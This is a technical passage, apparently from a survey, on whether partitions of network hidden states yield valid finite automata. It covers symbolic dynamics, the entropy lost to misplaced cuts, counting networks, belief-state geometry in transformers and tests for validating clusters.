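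The reply to Kolen works only if the partition is Markov. K-means does not ensure this, because it puts each boundary midway between two centres. It happens to work for the doubling map because trajectories usually spread evenly over the circle, so k-means divides the circle into nearly equal intervals, and exactly equal intervals form a Markov partition.

K-means no longer happens to find the right boundary when the map is lopsided. Let $f(x) = x/0.3$ for $x$ up to 0.3 and $f(x) = (1-x)/0.7$ above that. Typical trajectories again spread evenly between 0 and 1, so k-means with two centres puts them at 0.25 and 0.75 and the boundary at 0.5. The boundary that makes the partition both Markov and generating is at 0.3. With the boundary at 0.5, the points 0.27 and 0.37 share a region and both map to 0.9, so their itineraries are identical.

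As with the irrational cut of the doubling map, adding more cuts can't make this partition Markov, because the orbit of the boundary, 0.5, never repeats. It goes to 5/7, then 20/49, then 290/343. Each step on the falling part of the map adds a factor of 7 to the denominator, and the rising part never removes one.

### What a misplaced cut does to the entropy

Experimenters often make the same kind of arbitrary cut. They replace a measured signal, such as the temperature of a turbulent fluid, with one symbol when it is below a threshold and another when it is above. Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000), in *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, studied the effect on topological entropy, which measures how fast the number of possible itineraries grows. If $N_n$ is the number of different blocks of $n$ symbols, the entropy is

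$h = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\ln N_n}{n}$

Bollt and colleagues' main example was the tent map, which sends $x$ to $2x$ if $x$ is at most 1/2 and to $2 - 2x$ otherwise. With the cut at 1/2, every symbol sequence occurs and the entropy $h$ is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. They moved the cut to 1,024 positions and counted the blocks in a trajectory of about a million points. The measured entropy was typically below $\ln 2$. It was zero with the cut at either end of the interval and rose and fell irregularly in between.

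Two points at equal distances on either side of 1/2 have the same next value. If the cut is not at 1/2, some of these pairs lie on the same side of it and have identical itineraries, which explains part of the loss. Moving the cut farther from 1/2 creates more such pairs, so we might expect the entropy to keep falling.

But blocks that disappear can come back. Write a for a point below the cut and b for a point above it. Bollt and colleagues show that the block abbba is possible with the cut at 0.375, impossible at 0.3125 and possible again at 0.25. With the first cut, the points 0.36, 0.72, 0.56, 0.88, 0.24 produce it. With the last, 0.13, 0.26, 0.52, 0.96, 0.08 do. For these cuts we can work out the whole set of itineraries by hand:

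| Cut | Forbidden blocks | Growth in blocks per symbol | Entropy | Nodes in the smallest graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 2 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 0.375 | aba | 1.755 | 0.562 | 3 |
| 0.3125 | aba, abbba | 1.674 | 0.515 | 5 |
| 0.25 | aba | 1.755 | 0.562 | 3 |

(The graphs in the last column have at most one arrow per symbol from each node.) The misplaced cuts hide some of the map's variety and make its rule look more complicated. The extra nodes in the five-node graph come entirely from the cut, but someone who found that graph might conclude that the map has a memory.

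Cafaro and colleagues measured this apparent memory by estimating how many past symbols help predict the next one. For the tent map, no past symbols helped with the cut at 0.5, but three did at 0.444, four at 0.47 and five at 0.516. They also proved that splitting every region by where its points go next, much as CrySSMEx does, shortens a finite memory by one symbol each time until only the last symbol matters. Cuts added elsewhere could lengthen the memory, shorten it or leave it unchanged.

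Splitting a region by successor does not fix a badly placed boundary, though. Each new region corresponds to a pair of old symbols, so two points with the same itinerary before the split still have the same itinerary after it.

A good boundary is harder to find in two dimensions. For the Hénon map, a standard chaotic map of the plane, researchers conjecture that a generating partition has a complicated zigzag boundary. Bollt and colleagues used straight lines instead and again got an irregular entropy curve. They also got one from measurements of an oscillating chemical reaction. Their longer paper, *What symbolic dynamics do we get with a misplaced partition?* (2001), reports that the loss of entropy is sometimes extreme.

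Even a well-placed boundary may not yield a finite graph. ChaosBook's *Charting the State Space* explains that, in a typical system, longer sequences keep revealing new rules that forbid certain itineraries.

### Fitting the partition to the data

Even without knowing the equations, we can look for a partition whose symbols identify the points. Misplaced cuts lower the measured entropy, but choosing the partition with the highest measured entropy does not always work. *Estimating good discrete partitions from observed data* (Kennel and Buhl, 2003) gives a counterexample. If we divide the space into tiny boxes and assign each box a symbol at random, the symbols from any finite recording will look like independent coin tosses and have the highest possible entropy, but we learn nothing about the dynamics from them.

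Rubido and colleagues select partitions by entropy but avoid this problem by allowing only a few straight cuts. They also require the entropy per symbol to level off as the blocks get longer.

Kennel and Buhl look for symbolic false neighbours, which are points that are far apart even though their symbol sequences nearly match. At each time step, they turn the surrounding symbols into a point in a unit square. With two symbols, one coordinate is a binary fraction made from the present and past symbols, starting with the present one, and the other is made from the future symbols. Two time steps give nearby points in the square if their symbols agree for many steps in both directions.

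For each point in the square, the method finds the nearest neighbour and measures the distance between the two original states. It then ranks this distance against the distances between random pairs of states. A partition's score is the share of neighbours whose rank exceeds a threshold, usually between 0.01 and 0.3, and lower scores are better.

The search for the best partition uses a set of centres, each with a weight and a fixed symbol. Each state gets the symbol of the centre whose weight divided by its squared distance from the state is largest. With equal weights, this assigns each state to the nearest centre, as k-means does. Unlike in k-means, several centres can share a symbol, and a genetic algorithm moves the centres to reduce the number of false neighbours.

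On 2,000 points from the Ikeda map, a chaotic map of the plane, the method's partition was close to one computed from the map's equations. On 5,000 points from another map with 10% noise added, it was close to a generating partition of the noise-free map. These are good results for a method that uses only recorded data. No partition is strictly generating when there is noise, but partitions that avoid large errors still score better. *A locally optimal algorithm for estimating a generating partition* presents a related method that builds on a 2004 proposal by Hirata, Judd and Kilminster, whose objective resembles that of clustering.

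Kennel and Buhl warn that generating partitions are not unique and that the search has many competing solutions. The partition it finds may not be Markov. A low score is also the wrong goal for automaton extraction. For example, the parity network of van Rossem and Saxe used several hidden vectors that were far apart to represent the same state. A partition into *even* and *odd* rightly ignores the differences between them, but this method would count many of them as false neighbours.

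### The rotating point

Kolen's second argument concerns the number of regions as well as their position. In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, Kolen and Pollack (1993) imagine a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes r if it is in the right half of its circle and l if it is in the left. They call a run of r's followed by a run of l's a sentence.

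Suppose the dot starts at 0.01 and moves 0.15 of a turn between checks, and the right half runs from 0 to 0.5. The record is four r's, three l's, three r's, four l's, three r's and three l's, and then it repeats. Each sentence is a run of r's followed by a run of l's. At any fixed speed there are at most three different sentences, and the numbers of r's and l's in a sentence differ by at most one.

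Kolen and Pollack then pool the sentences from many dots that spin at different speeds. Slower dots produce longer runs, so the pooled set contains sentences of every length, each with nearly equal numbers of r's and l's. No finite automaton can recognise this set, because it would have to count arbitrarily long runs. A context-free grammar, which is a more powerful kind of rule system, can describe the set because it can match two counts.

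If the observer divides the circle into three regions, r, c and l, each sentence has three runs of nearly equal length. No context-free grammar can match three counts, so the language needs a more powerful, context-sensitive grammar. Adding one region therefore changes the language from context-free to context-sensitive, even though the wheels have not changed. Kolen and Pollack call this the observers' paradox.

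The result depends heavily on the pooling. A single dot with a fixed speed produces at most three sentences when there are two regions and at most seven when there are three, and a finite automaton can recognise any finite set of sentences. Kolen and Pollack also describe a single system in which a slow chaotic process varies the speed, producing runs with lengths in the hundreds. But unless the speed can come arbitrarily close to zero, the run length has a maximum and the set of sentences is again finite.

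### One irrational rotation

If a dot moves around a circle by an irrational fraction $\alpha$ of a turn at each step, no finite graph generates exactly its possible itineraries, no matter how the circle is divided into two or more arcs.

Suppose there were such a graph. Any infinite path through a finite graph returns to some node, so the graph contains a loop. Going round this loop forever gives an itinerary that repeats every $p$ steps, for some $p$. The dot would be in the same arc at steps 0, $p$, $2p$ and so on. But $p\alpha$ is also irrational, so the positions at these steps come arbitrarily close to every point of the circle, and some of them must lie in another arc.

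Sensitivity to initial conditions does not cause this failure, since two dots on the same wheel always stay the same distance apart. The doubling map, by contrast, doubles small errors at every step, yet if the cuts are in the right places, a finite graph describes its itineraries exactly. Whether a system is chaotic therefore does not determine whether it has an exact finite graph.

The two systems also differ in how well a finite machine can approximate them. If $\alpha = \sqrt{2} - 1$, which is very close to 408/985, a machine with 985 equally spaced positions that advances by 408 of them at each step stays within 0.01 of a turn of the true dot for about 26,000 steps. With 985 intervals for the doubling map, a prediction from the middle of the starting interval is guaranteed to stay within 0.01 for only four steps. The rotation's error grows by the same small amount at each step instead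 of doubling. Networks that count by turning a vector slightly too far accumulate errors in the same gradual way.

### How much the observer decides

Kolen concludes that the "researcher's bias" determines whether a dynamical system is equivalent to a finite automaton. Kolen and Pollack go further and argue that a physical system's computational complexity, unlike its mass, depends on how someone measures the system as well as on the system itself. They extend arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that physical objects can be interpreted as running almost any program.

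This is hard to dispute for the spinning wheel. It has no input letters or output symbols, so the observer has to choose the regions, the sampling rate, where each sentence starts and which wheels to pool.

A trained network leaves much less to choose, because its task fixes the input letters and its readout fixes the outputs. The Myhill–Nerode classes then follow from its behaviour alone, and if there are finitely many of them, every observer should arrive at the same smallest automaton. Kolen's first argument against clustering uses essentially this definition of a state, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the choice of machine is a matter of bias. Casey's theorem also guarantees that the state space of a network that tolerates noise contains regions corresponding to the states of that automaton.

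Partitions of a system without input also differ in how well they describe it. The tent map's entropy is $\ln 2$, and no division into finitely many intervals can give a higher value, so a partition that gives a lower one underestimates the map's entropy. No choice of arcs gives an irrational rotation a finite graph. The causal structure among the symbols varies with the partition, which is why Cafaro and colleagues call causal structure observer-dependent. But each value of the tent map depends only on the one before it, whichever partition is used.

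Kolen's three-unit network proves that extraction can fail in this way, but not how often it does. Training a network on a finite-state language discourages sensitivity to differences between equivalent hidden states, because that sensitivity would eventually change the network's answers. When Wang and colleagues tested Kolen's objection on such networks, most of their extractions succeeded. The objection applies more strongly to networks that generate chaotic signals, and to any network whose extracted machine has been checked over only a few steps.

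Kolen makes an exception for engineering. Someone who trains a network only to obtain a finite-state machine can discard the network afterwards, so its dynamics hardly matter. He compares training to linear programming methods that reach a solution on the edge of the allowed region by moving through its interior. Similarly, a network passes through many mechanisms that can be interpreted as several different finite-state machines before it yields a usable one. The engineer can test that machine directly, even if it was never a correct description of the network.

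## Computations that need infinitely many states

Some tasks require infinitely many states. No finite automaton can exactly describe a network that performs one of these tasks, even if the network's dynamics are not chaotic. A finite automaton may still approximate the network well, depending largely on how later updates affect small errors.

### Counting with one number

The strings $a^n b^n$ consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After reading seven b's, a machine must accept if they followed seven a's, but not if they followed eight. The same reasoning separates any two different numbers of a's, so each number has its own Myhill–Nerode class, and there are infinitely many classes.

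A single hidden value is enough to keep count. Start with $h = 1$, let each a halve $h$, and let each b double it. After $n$ a's and $m$ b's, $h = 2^{m-n}$, which equals 1 exactly when the counts match. (A second unit would have to check that no a follows a b.)

If we divide the range of $h$ into regions of width 0.001, every count of ten or more falls into the lowest region, since $2^{-10}$ is about 0.00098. Breadth-first extraction, which tries each letter on only one hidden state per region, gives this region a loop on a. The resulting automaton is correct for up to ten a's but treats any larger number as ten, so it rejects $a^{12}b^{12}$ and accepts $a^{12}b^{10}$.

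Halving the width of every region extends the count by only one. If the regions get thinner towards zero, far fewer are needed, because one region per count is enough. But any finite partition puts two different counts in the same region, and some number of b's should lead to acceptance after one count and rejection after the other.

This problem differs from chaos. On a string $a^n b^n$, each a halves the distance between two hidden values and each b doubles it, so an error of 0.01 in the starting value is still 0.01 at the end. An error that arises at the switch from a's to b's is only doubled, so twenty b's make it about a million times larger.

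### How trained networks count

In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe simple recurrent networks with two hidden units that learned a similar method. The networks read one string $a^n b^n$ after another and predicted the next letter. No network can predict when the first b will come, but after that the number of a's determines when the next string begins.

In a typical trained network, each a moves the hidden state to the other side of a fixed point and multiplies its distance from that point by about 0.775. The first b moves the state close to a second fixed point. Each further b moves it to the other side of this second point and multiplies the distance by about 1.36, until the state crosses the readout's boundary and the network predicts an a.

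For perfect counting, the product of the two factors must be 1. Here it is 1.054, so in a linear approximation the final distance from the second fixed point grows by 5.4% for each extra a and b. Because the hidden state alternates between sides of the fixed point, it is on the other side one b before the end. The boundary therefore only has to separate the final distance from the distance two b's earlier, which is smaller by a factor of $1.36^2 \approx 1.85$. Since $1.054^{11}$ is less than 1.85 and $1.054^{12}$ is more, one boundary works for counts from 1 to about 12. Without the alternation, it would work only up to about 6. Wiles and colleagues did find that networks without it typically generalised less well.

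They trained the networks on strings with $n$ from 1 to 11. Many of them also handled $n = 12$ and $n = 13$, and one reached $n = 18$. An automaton with a separate state for each count in the training strings would have failed at $n = 12$.

Gradient descent repeatedly found this solution and lost it again. For the network to count high, its hidden state must approach one fixed point slowly and leave the other slowly, so both factors must be close to 1. But an attracting point becomes a repelling one at exactly 1, so a small change in the weights can destroy the solution. Hill climbing, which changes the weights at random and keeps a change only if predictions improve, was more stable and produced a network that counted to 49.

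The same mechanism extends to strings $a^n b^n c^n$, which no context-free grammar can describe. While the network reads the b's, it counts down along one direction to predict when the c's will start, and counts up along another to predict how many there will be. In one such network, the factors were 0.725 and 1.42 for the a's and b's, and 0.762 and 1.34 for the b's and c's, so both products were close to 1.

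Wiles and colleagues point out that an automaton with 100 states could describe the network that counts to 49. This description would be accurate, and in one sense more realistic, since noise limits any physical network to finite-state computations. But it does not explain why a network trained on short strings should handle longer ones. The matched factors explain both why the network generalises and why it eventually fails.

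More recent networks have a similar limit. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) describes recurrent networks, LSTMs and state-space models as counting with a graded state that drifts as the input gets longer.

The number of states a task needs is also a poor guide to its difficulty. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) compares several architectures on parity, counting modulo 3 and balanced brackets of one type. Attention-based models failed on parity and counting modulo 3, which need two and three states, but did very well on the brackets, which need infinitely many.

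### A test for regular languages

If extraction keeps producing larger automata, the network may need a finer partition, or there may be no finite automaton to find. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, devised a test to tell these cases apart.

Blair and Pollack start with two regions of hidden states, those the readout accepts and those it rejects. They then repeatedly split each region according to which regions its points move to on each letter. If every region eventually has a single successor for each letter, the splitting stops, and they prove that the resulting automaton matches the network on every string. If the network's language is not regular, the splitting never stops. In the halving and doubling counter, for example, there are always more counts to separate.

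A computer can't split a continuum exactly, so Blair and Pollack replaced the space of hidden states with a grid of points. The splitting always ends on a finite grid, even if the language is not regular, so they ran it on two grids, 200 by 200 and 500 by 500, and compared the sizes of the automata. Automata of similar size suggest that the language is regular, while a much larger automaton on the finer grid suggests that it is not.

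They applied the test to second-order networks with two hidden units, trained on Tomita's original small sets of strings. All seven networks classified their training strings correctly.

| Grammar | States needed | States, coarse grid | States, fine grid | After more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 | still not regular |
| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 | still not regular |
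| 4 | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 states |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 | |
| 6 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 states |
| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 | still not regular |

Five of the seven networks apparently learned a non-regular language, one that no finite automaton recognises, although a small automaton would also have fitted the data. Blair and Pollack suggest that such a language is the easier solution for this kind of network when the data are sparse. With more training, two of the five learned a regular language instead, but the other three had not changed after 10,000 passes through the data.

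The change can be abrupt. After 371 passes, the network for grammar 4 still gave 2,564 states on the fine grid. One pass later it gave four, although the weights had moved a distance of only 0.004.

The hidden states of the network trained on grammar 5 were scattered, with no visible clusters, yet the method found a seven-state automaton. K-means would probably have missed it. Because the splitting never separates equivalent states, finding seven states instead of grammar 5's four suggests that the network had learned a different language that fits the same training strings.

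Blair and Pollack call the test strong empirical evidence rather than a formal proof. Grammar 5 shows that a coarse grid can make a regular language look too complicated. The test could also make a nonregular language look regular. For the halving and doubling counter, going from 200 points to 500 adds only one or two counts, because $\log_2(500/200)$ is about 1.3, so the automaton would hardly grow. The test is also practical only for small networks, since with ten hidden units the fine grid would have about $10^{27}$ points.

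### Two source states, infinitely many beliefs

Prediction can require infinitely many states even when a very small machine produced the data. Suppose a hidden source is in state 1 or state 2. At each step it emits a 1 or a 2, which matches its current state with probability 0.8, and then it stays in the same state with probability 0.9.

An ideal predictor needs the belief state, the probability distribution over the source's states given the reports so far. With two states, this is a single number $b$, the probability that the source is in state 1 at the time of the next report. Suppose $b = 0.5$ and the report is 1. By Bayes' rule, the source was in state 1 with probability 0.8. It may then have switched, so the new belief is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. In general, a report of 1 changes $b$ to

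$b' = 0.1 + 0.8 \cdot \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.2\,(1-b)}$

The rule for a report of 2 has 0.8 and 0.2 exchanged in the fraction.

| Reports so far | Belief in state 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 1, 1 | 0.835 |
| 1, 2 | 0.433 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.862 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.547 |

A run of 1s raises the belief $b$ at every step, towards a limit of about 0.872 that it never reaches. The next report is a 1 with probability $0.2 + 0.6b$, so each of these beliefs requires a different prediction. No finite automaton can make all these predictions exactly.

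Cutting the beliefs at 0.5 gives two regions, one for each state of the source, but these regions don't satisfy the automaton condition. The histories "1" and "1, 1" are in the same region, yet a report of 2 moves the first across the cut and leaves the second on the same side. The condition fails because the region does not record how strong the evidence was.

For some sources, an observer can have only finitely many beliefs about the source's state. One example, from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the groups of three begin can have 36 different beliefs. A finite automaton can therefore compute the exact probabilities of the next bit, but it is much larger than the five-state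 source.

### Rounding a belief

Finitely many regions can still approximate beliefs about the two-state source well, because updating brings beliefs closer together. The distance between two beliefs is the difference between their log-odds, where a belief $b$ has log-odds $\log(b/(1-b))$. A report of 1 adds $\log 4$ to the log-odds of both, so the distance stays the same. Accounting for the possibility that the source has switched then reduces the distance to at most 0.8 of its previous value.

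Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, use this contraction to prove that a finite machine can keep its error bounded forever if the source is known, has finitely many states and symbols, and allows every transition. The machine rounds each updated belief to a grid. As in a contracting network with rounded hidden states, the total error never exceeds $\eta/(1-\lambda)$, where $\eta$ is the largest rounding error and $\lambda$ is 0.8 in our example.

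Grid points 0.04 apart give $\eta = 0.02$ and a total error of at most 0.1. About 110 points cover all beliefs between 0.1 and 0.9. The machine then assigns any future event, however distant, a probability within a factor of 1.11 of the correct one.

One could instead remember only the most recent reports. Given the same contraction factor, the last 14 reports are enough for this accuracy, but they have 16,384 possible combinations. The grid is far smaller because different histories can lead to nearly the same belief.

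No such bound holds for the counter. It has to preserve the differences between counts, so its updates can't shrink them permanently. A machine that merges two counts gives the wrong answer on some string, and this error can't be small when the only possible answers are accept and reject.

The average error can still be tiny. If each a is followed by another with probability 1/2, only about one string in a million has more than 20 a's, so an automaton that counts to 20 will almost never fail. We therefore can't tell from a high score on typical strings which kind of task the network has learned.

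### Predicting the future and producing it

The number of states an automaton needs depends on how we use it, even for a source whose beliefs contract. Feng and Meng compare an automaton used to answer questions about the future with one used to generate a continuation by sampling each symbol and feeding it back into the state.

Their example is a source with two states that switches state with probability 0.2 and misreports its state with probability 0.1. They built a machine with 29 states that answers questions about any future event, allowing an error of 0.1 in the logarithm of each probability. A second machine had to give the probability of every possible continuation with the same accuracy. Their construction used 257 states for continuations of 100 symbols and 3,139 for 10,000. The proven lower bounds are far smaller, at 6 and 11 states, so smaller machines may exist.

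However, the number of states must grow with the length of the continuation. The probability of a continuation is a product of next-symbol probabilities, so small errors in the factors can add up even though the error in the belief stays bounded. Feng and Meng prove that for two-state sources of this kind, predicting a continuation of $T$ symbols with error $\varepsilon$ requires memory of order $\log(T/\varepsilon)$ bits.

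The number of states needed stops growing with the length of the continuation if the machine can make a random choice that does not appear in its output. The machine draws one of the source's two states according to its current belief and then simulates the source from there. It uses the approximate belief only for this draw, so 31 states are enough for continuations of any length. A network with its own supply of random numbers can therefore use far fewer states to imitate a source than a network whose state must be determined by the symbols it has produced.

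### Belief geometry in trained networks

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers represent such beliefs. They trained a small transformer on a source with three hidden states, each favouring a different symbol. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs for this source form a fractal.

The researchers then fitted a linear map to the correct beliefs from the transformer's residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. The map reproduced the fractal from the final layer's 64-dimensional vectors. A map fitted to only 20% of the inputs also worked on held-out data. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs before fitting, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

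The source with 36 beliefs was a harder test because many of the beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The transformer still represented them differently, and distances between its representations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The full arrangement of beliefs appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers, so clustering a single layer would have merged beliefs that lead to different futures.

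A linear map shows that the information is present, but not how the network computes or uses it. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studied the computation in a one-layer transformer. The transformer has no recurrent state in which to update a belief step by step, so its attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol. In one example, a symbol's weight was multiplied by 0.55 for each position further back, as expected from the source's switching rate. The sums formed a different fractal from the correct beliefs, and the next part of the layer converted them into something close to those beliefs.

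*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) found the same geometry in simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and transformers. Untrained networks fitted it poorly, so the geometry is better evidence of learning than clusters, which untrained networks often have too.

Two of the sources cannot be produced by any hidden Markov model with finitely many states, although a vector of a few numbers is enough to predict them. The trained networks represented these vectors almost perfectly. An approximation based on the last three symbols fitted much worse. For such a source, a short list of coordinates describes the hidden states exactly, but a finite list of regions can only approximate them.

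A single partition is even less practical for sources with several independent parts. According to Jerpelea's *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers trained on such sources encode a separate belief about each part, in nearly perpendicular directions. If there are five parts and each belief needs 100 regions, five separate partitions need 500 regions in total, while one partition of the whole space needs ten billion.

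The evidence from natural language is weaker, mainly because nobody knows the correct beliefs. Jerpelea avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text. While one language model wrote the text, he pushed its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, moving at random between neighbouring directions. He then trained a small transformer on the text. A linear map from the transformer's activations identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the writing model and the ring.

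Much of that success doesn't require knowing how the variable moves. A second transformer, trained on text where the variable could jump to any of the other seven directions, reached 52% on the same test. The difference between the two transformers disappeared on text before the first switch, where knowing the ring doesn't help. This suggests that the first transformer had learned something about the transitions, but that most of the signal came from recognising the current direction.

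Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched an existing language model, Gemma-2-9B, without knowing what its hidden variables might be. He looked for groups of features whose activity formed a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Because such a shape can arise even if each feature simply responds to a different kind of text, he checked whether a position in the shape predicted the next word better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed this check in at least one of two tests. Only one of the five had corners with clear enough meanings for a further test, in which Levinson pushed the activations towards a corner and checked whether the text changed to match. That group scored higher than any other he tested this way, including randomly assembled ones, but he calls the evidence preliminary.

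*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) adds that language models' beliefs about numerical data can lie on curved surfaces, where the straight-line distance that k-means uses may be misleading.

### Networks that imitate a hidden Markov model

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Elia Torre and colleagues studied networks that produce data instead of predicting it. The networks learn to turn random numbers into outputs that imitate those of a hidden Markov source. As mentioned at the start, these networks have a single fixed point without input but move around closed orbits with several slow zones when the input is random.

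The slow zones look like discrete states because the network spends most of its time there. Torre and colleagues found that the most likely output takes, on average, more than eight steps to change in the slow zones and fewer than two in the fast stretches between them. Most recorded hidden states therefore lie in the slow zones, where a clustering program would find them. Each zone also has its own output probabilities.

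The switches between zones are also fairly clear-cut. When the researchers repeatedly restarted a network from a point in a fast stretch, with different random inputs, it followed nearly the same path each time. When they restarted it from a point in a slow zone, some runs left the zone and others stayed. In a network that imitated a two-state source, one group of three neurons triggered the switches in each direction. Silencing these neurons kept the network in its current zone, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one.

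But the zones are not stable regions of the kind that Casey's theorem describes. Without the random input, the hidden state leaves them and settles at the fixed point. Two hidden states in the same zone can also respond differently to the same later inputs, because other neurons accumulate the random input until it is enough to trigger a switch.

The timing of the switches may also differ from the source's. The two-state source leaves its state with probability 0.05 at each step, no matter how long it has been there. About 23% of its stays end within five steps, and 13% last more than 40. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as quasi-periodic, and a regular rhythm would make very short and very long stays rarer. Three of their four measures of success use only single outputs or consecutive pairs, so they barely test the lengths of stays. The fourth compares whole sequences,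 and the networks came close to the source on it, so the difference in timing may be modest.

The number of zones is not a reliable count of the source's states either. Torre and colleagues trained networks on chains of two to five hidden states, in which the output probabilities shift gradually from one end of the chain to the other. Networks trained on longer chains did not have more slow zones. They represented the intermediate probabilities by changing the angle of the readout relative to the orbit. Clustering the networks' hidden states by zone would therefore give two groups for the five-state chain, the same number as for the two-state chain.

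## Testing a proposed partition

K-means returns clusters whether or not the network has stable regions, so we need tests that a partition could fail. Researchers have used five kinds of test, and a bad partition can pass any one of them.

### Transitions on unseen sequences

The simplest test is to fix the regions and the transition table, run the network on new sequences, and count how often the table predicts the next region correctly. These sequences must not have been used in any earlier choice. For example, Dong and colleagues add clusters until the automaton agrees with the network as often as a user requires, so the sequences used to measure that agreement can't also be used for the test.

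High agreement on transitions does not guarantee correct answers. With the bad cut at 0.95, the majority automaton for the steeper one-unit parity network predicts one transition wrongly in each string. On strings of 100 letters, it therefore predicts 99% of the transitions correctly but gives the wrong answer for every string.

A partition with one region gets a perfect score, so agreement is informative only when compared with a baseline, such as the same clustering applied to an untrained network.

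### The region before last

If the current region is a genuine state, knowing which regions came earlier should not help us predict the next one. We can check this on unseen sequences by comparing a predictor that uses only the current region with one that also uses the region before it.

The difference can be small, as it is for the weather in the Land of Oz. Merging sun and rain into "no snow", as before, gives a record that is not a Markov chain. Knowing today's symbol reduces the average surprise about tomorrow's by 0.014 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and knowing yesterday's as well reduces it by only another 0.001. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for each extra parameter, would typically select a Markov chain, wrongly, until we had several thousand days of data.

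Random labels also pass this test, because neither the current label nor the previous one predicts anything. We should therefore check how much knowing the current region improves prediction before checking whether the previous region improves it further.

The test can also mislead if we ignore the input. When a parity network reads fair coin tosses, its sequence of *even* and *odd* regions is itself a series of fair coin tosses. The current region then appears useless for predicting the next one, although the partition is perfect. The current region and the next letter together determine the next region. For a network that reads input, we should therefore give both predictors the next letter.

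### Letting the symbols run freely

In a free-running comparison, the fitted chain generates a long sequence of regions by itself. We then compare this sequence with the network's itinerary by how often each region appears, how long stays last and which blocks occur. This can expose errors that build up over many steps, or show that the network switches regions more regularly than a Markov chain would.

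Matching the statistics does not show that the symbols track the computation. When the input is random, a fair coin reproduces the statistics of the parity network's regions, but it does not compute parity.

### Swapping hidden states and replacing them with centres

If two hidden states belong to the same region, exchanging them should not change what the network does next. We can test this without modifying the network by adding the same ending to two strings that lead to the region and comparing the outputs, as in the query method of Weiss and colleagues. A single disagreement shows that the region is not a valid automaton state, but agreement on the endings we tried does not rule out disagreement on others.

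This test is harder to interpret in a transformer because, after we overwrite one activation vector, later positions still use other vectors computed from the original text. If swapping vectors within a region doesn't change the output, the region may be right, or the network may not use that vector. We therefore also need to swap vectors between regions, which should change the output more.

Even a clear difference between the two sets can come from distance alone. K-means groups nearby vectors, and a continuous network gives similar outputs for nearby vectors wherever the boundaries lie. A stricter comparison would use pairs of vectors from different regions that are no farther apart than the pairs from the same region.

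The last test replaces a hidden state with the centre of its region, which removes all information except the symbol. The copying network of Brenner and Koppe would fail this test because it stores the sequence in the exact position within a region. But a failure can be hard to interpret, since the centre may lie where the network never produces a hidden state. The parity network of van Rossem and Saxe represents one state by several vectors that are far apart, and their average may not behave like any of them. Swaps avoid this problem because they use only hidden states the network has produced.

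### Markovian Circuit Tracing

X's benchmark, *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, applies most of these tests to networks for which the correct answer is known. The data come from sources with four hidden states and six visible symbols. The sources share the same transition probabilities but differ in how much their symbols reveal about the current state. In the easy source, three of the four states each emit one symbol with probability 0.72 or more, while in the hard source no state emits any symbol with probability above 0.25.

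X trained two-layer transformers with 64-dimensional activations on sequences of 40 symbols, using five random seeds at each of the three levels of observability. All 15 models trained until their loss was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible predictor's, so a failure in the later tests does not mean that a model had failed to learn its task.

K-means then divided the activations at one point in the network into four clusters. X fitted the clusters on 60% of a separate set of 800 sequences, matched them to the source's states using the known labels, and estimated the transitions on 20% that had played no part in the fitting. The score compares the true transition matrix $T$ with the recovered matrix $\hat T$:

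$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} T_{ij}\ln\frac{T_{ij}}{\hat T_{ij}}$

This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over the four rows. A perfect match scores 0, and a table that assigns probability 1/4 to every transition scores 0.367.

| Source of the labels | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
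| Trained transformer, labels shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Clusters of the last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |

Compared only with shuffled labels, the easy result looks like a clear success, the medium result a partial one, and the hard result a failure. The remaining tests gave a similar ranking. The first two rows of the next table show reductions in surprise, in nats, and the other rows show divergences between output distributions.

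| Test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from knowing the current region | 0.104 | 0.032 | 0.0004 |
| Further gain from the region before it | 0.011 | 0.005 | none |
| Change in output after a swap within a region | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Change in output after a swap between regions | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Distance from the target state's output, before replacement | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
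| The same, after replacement with the target's centre | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
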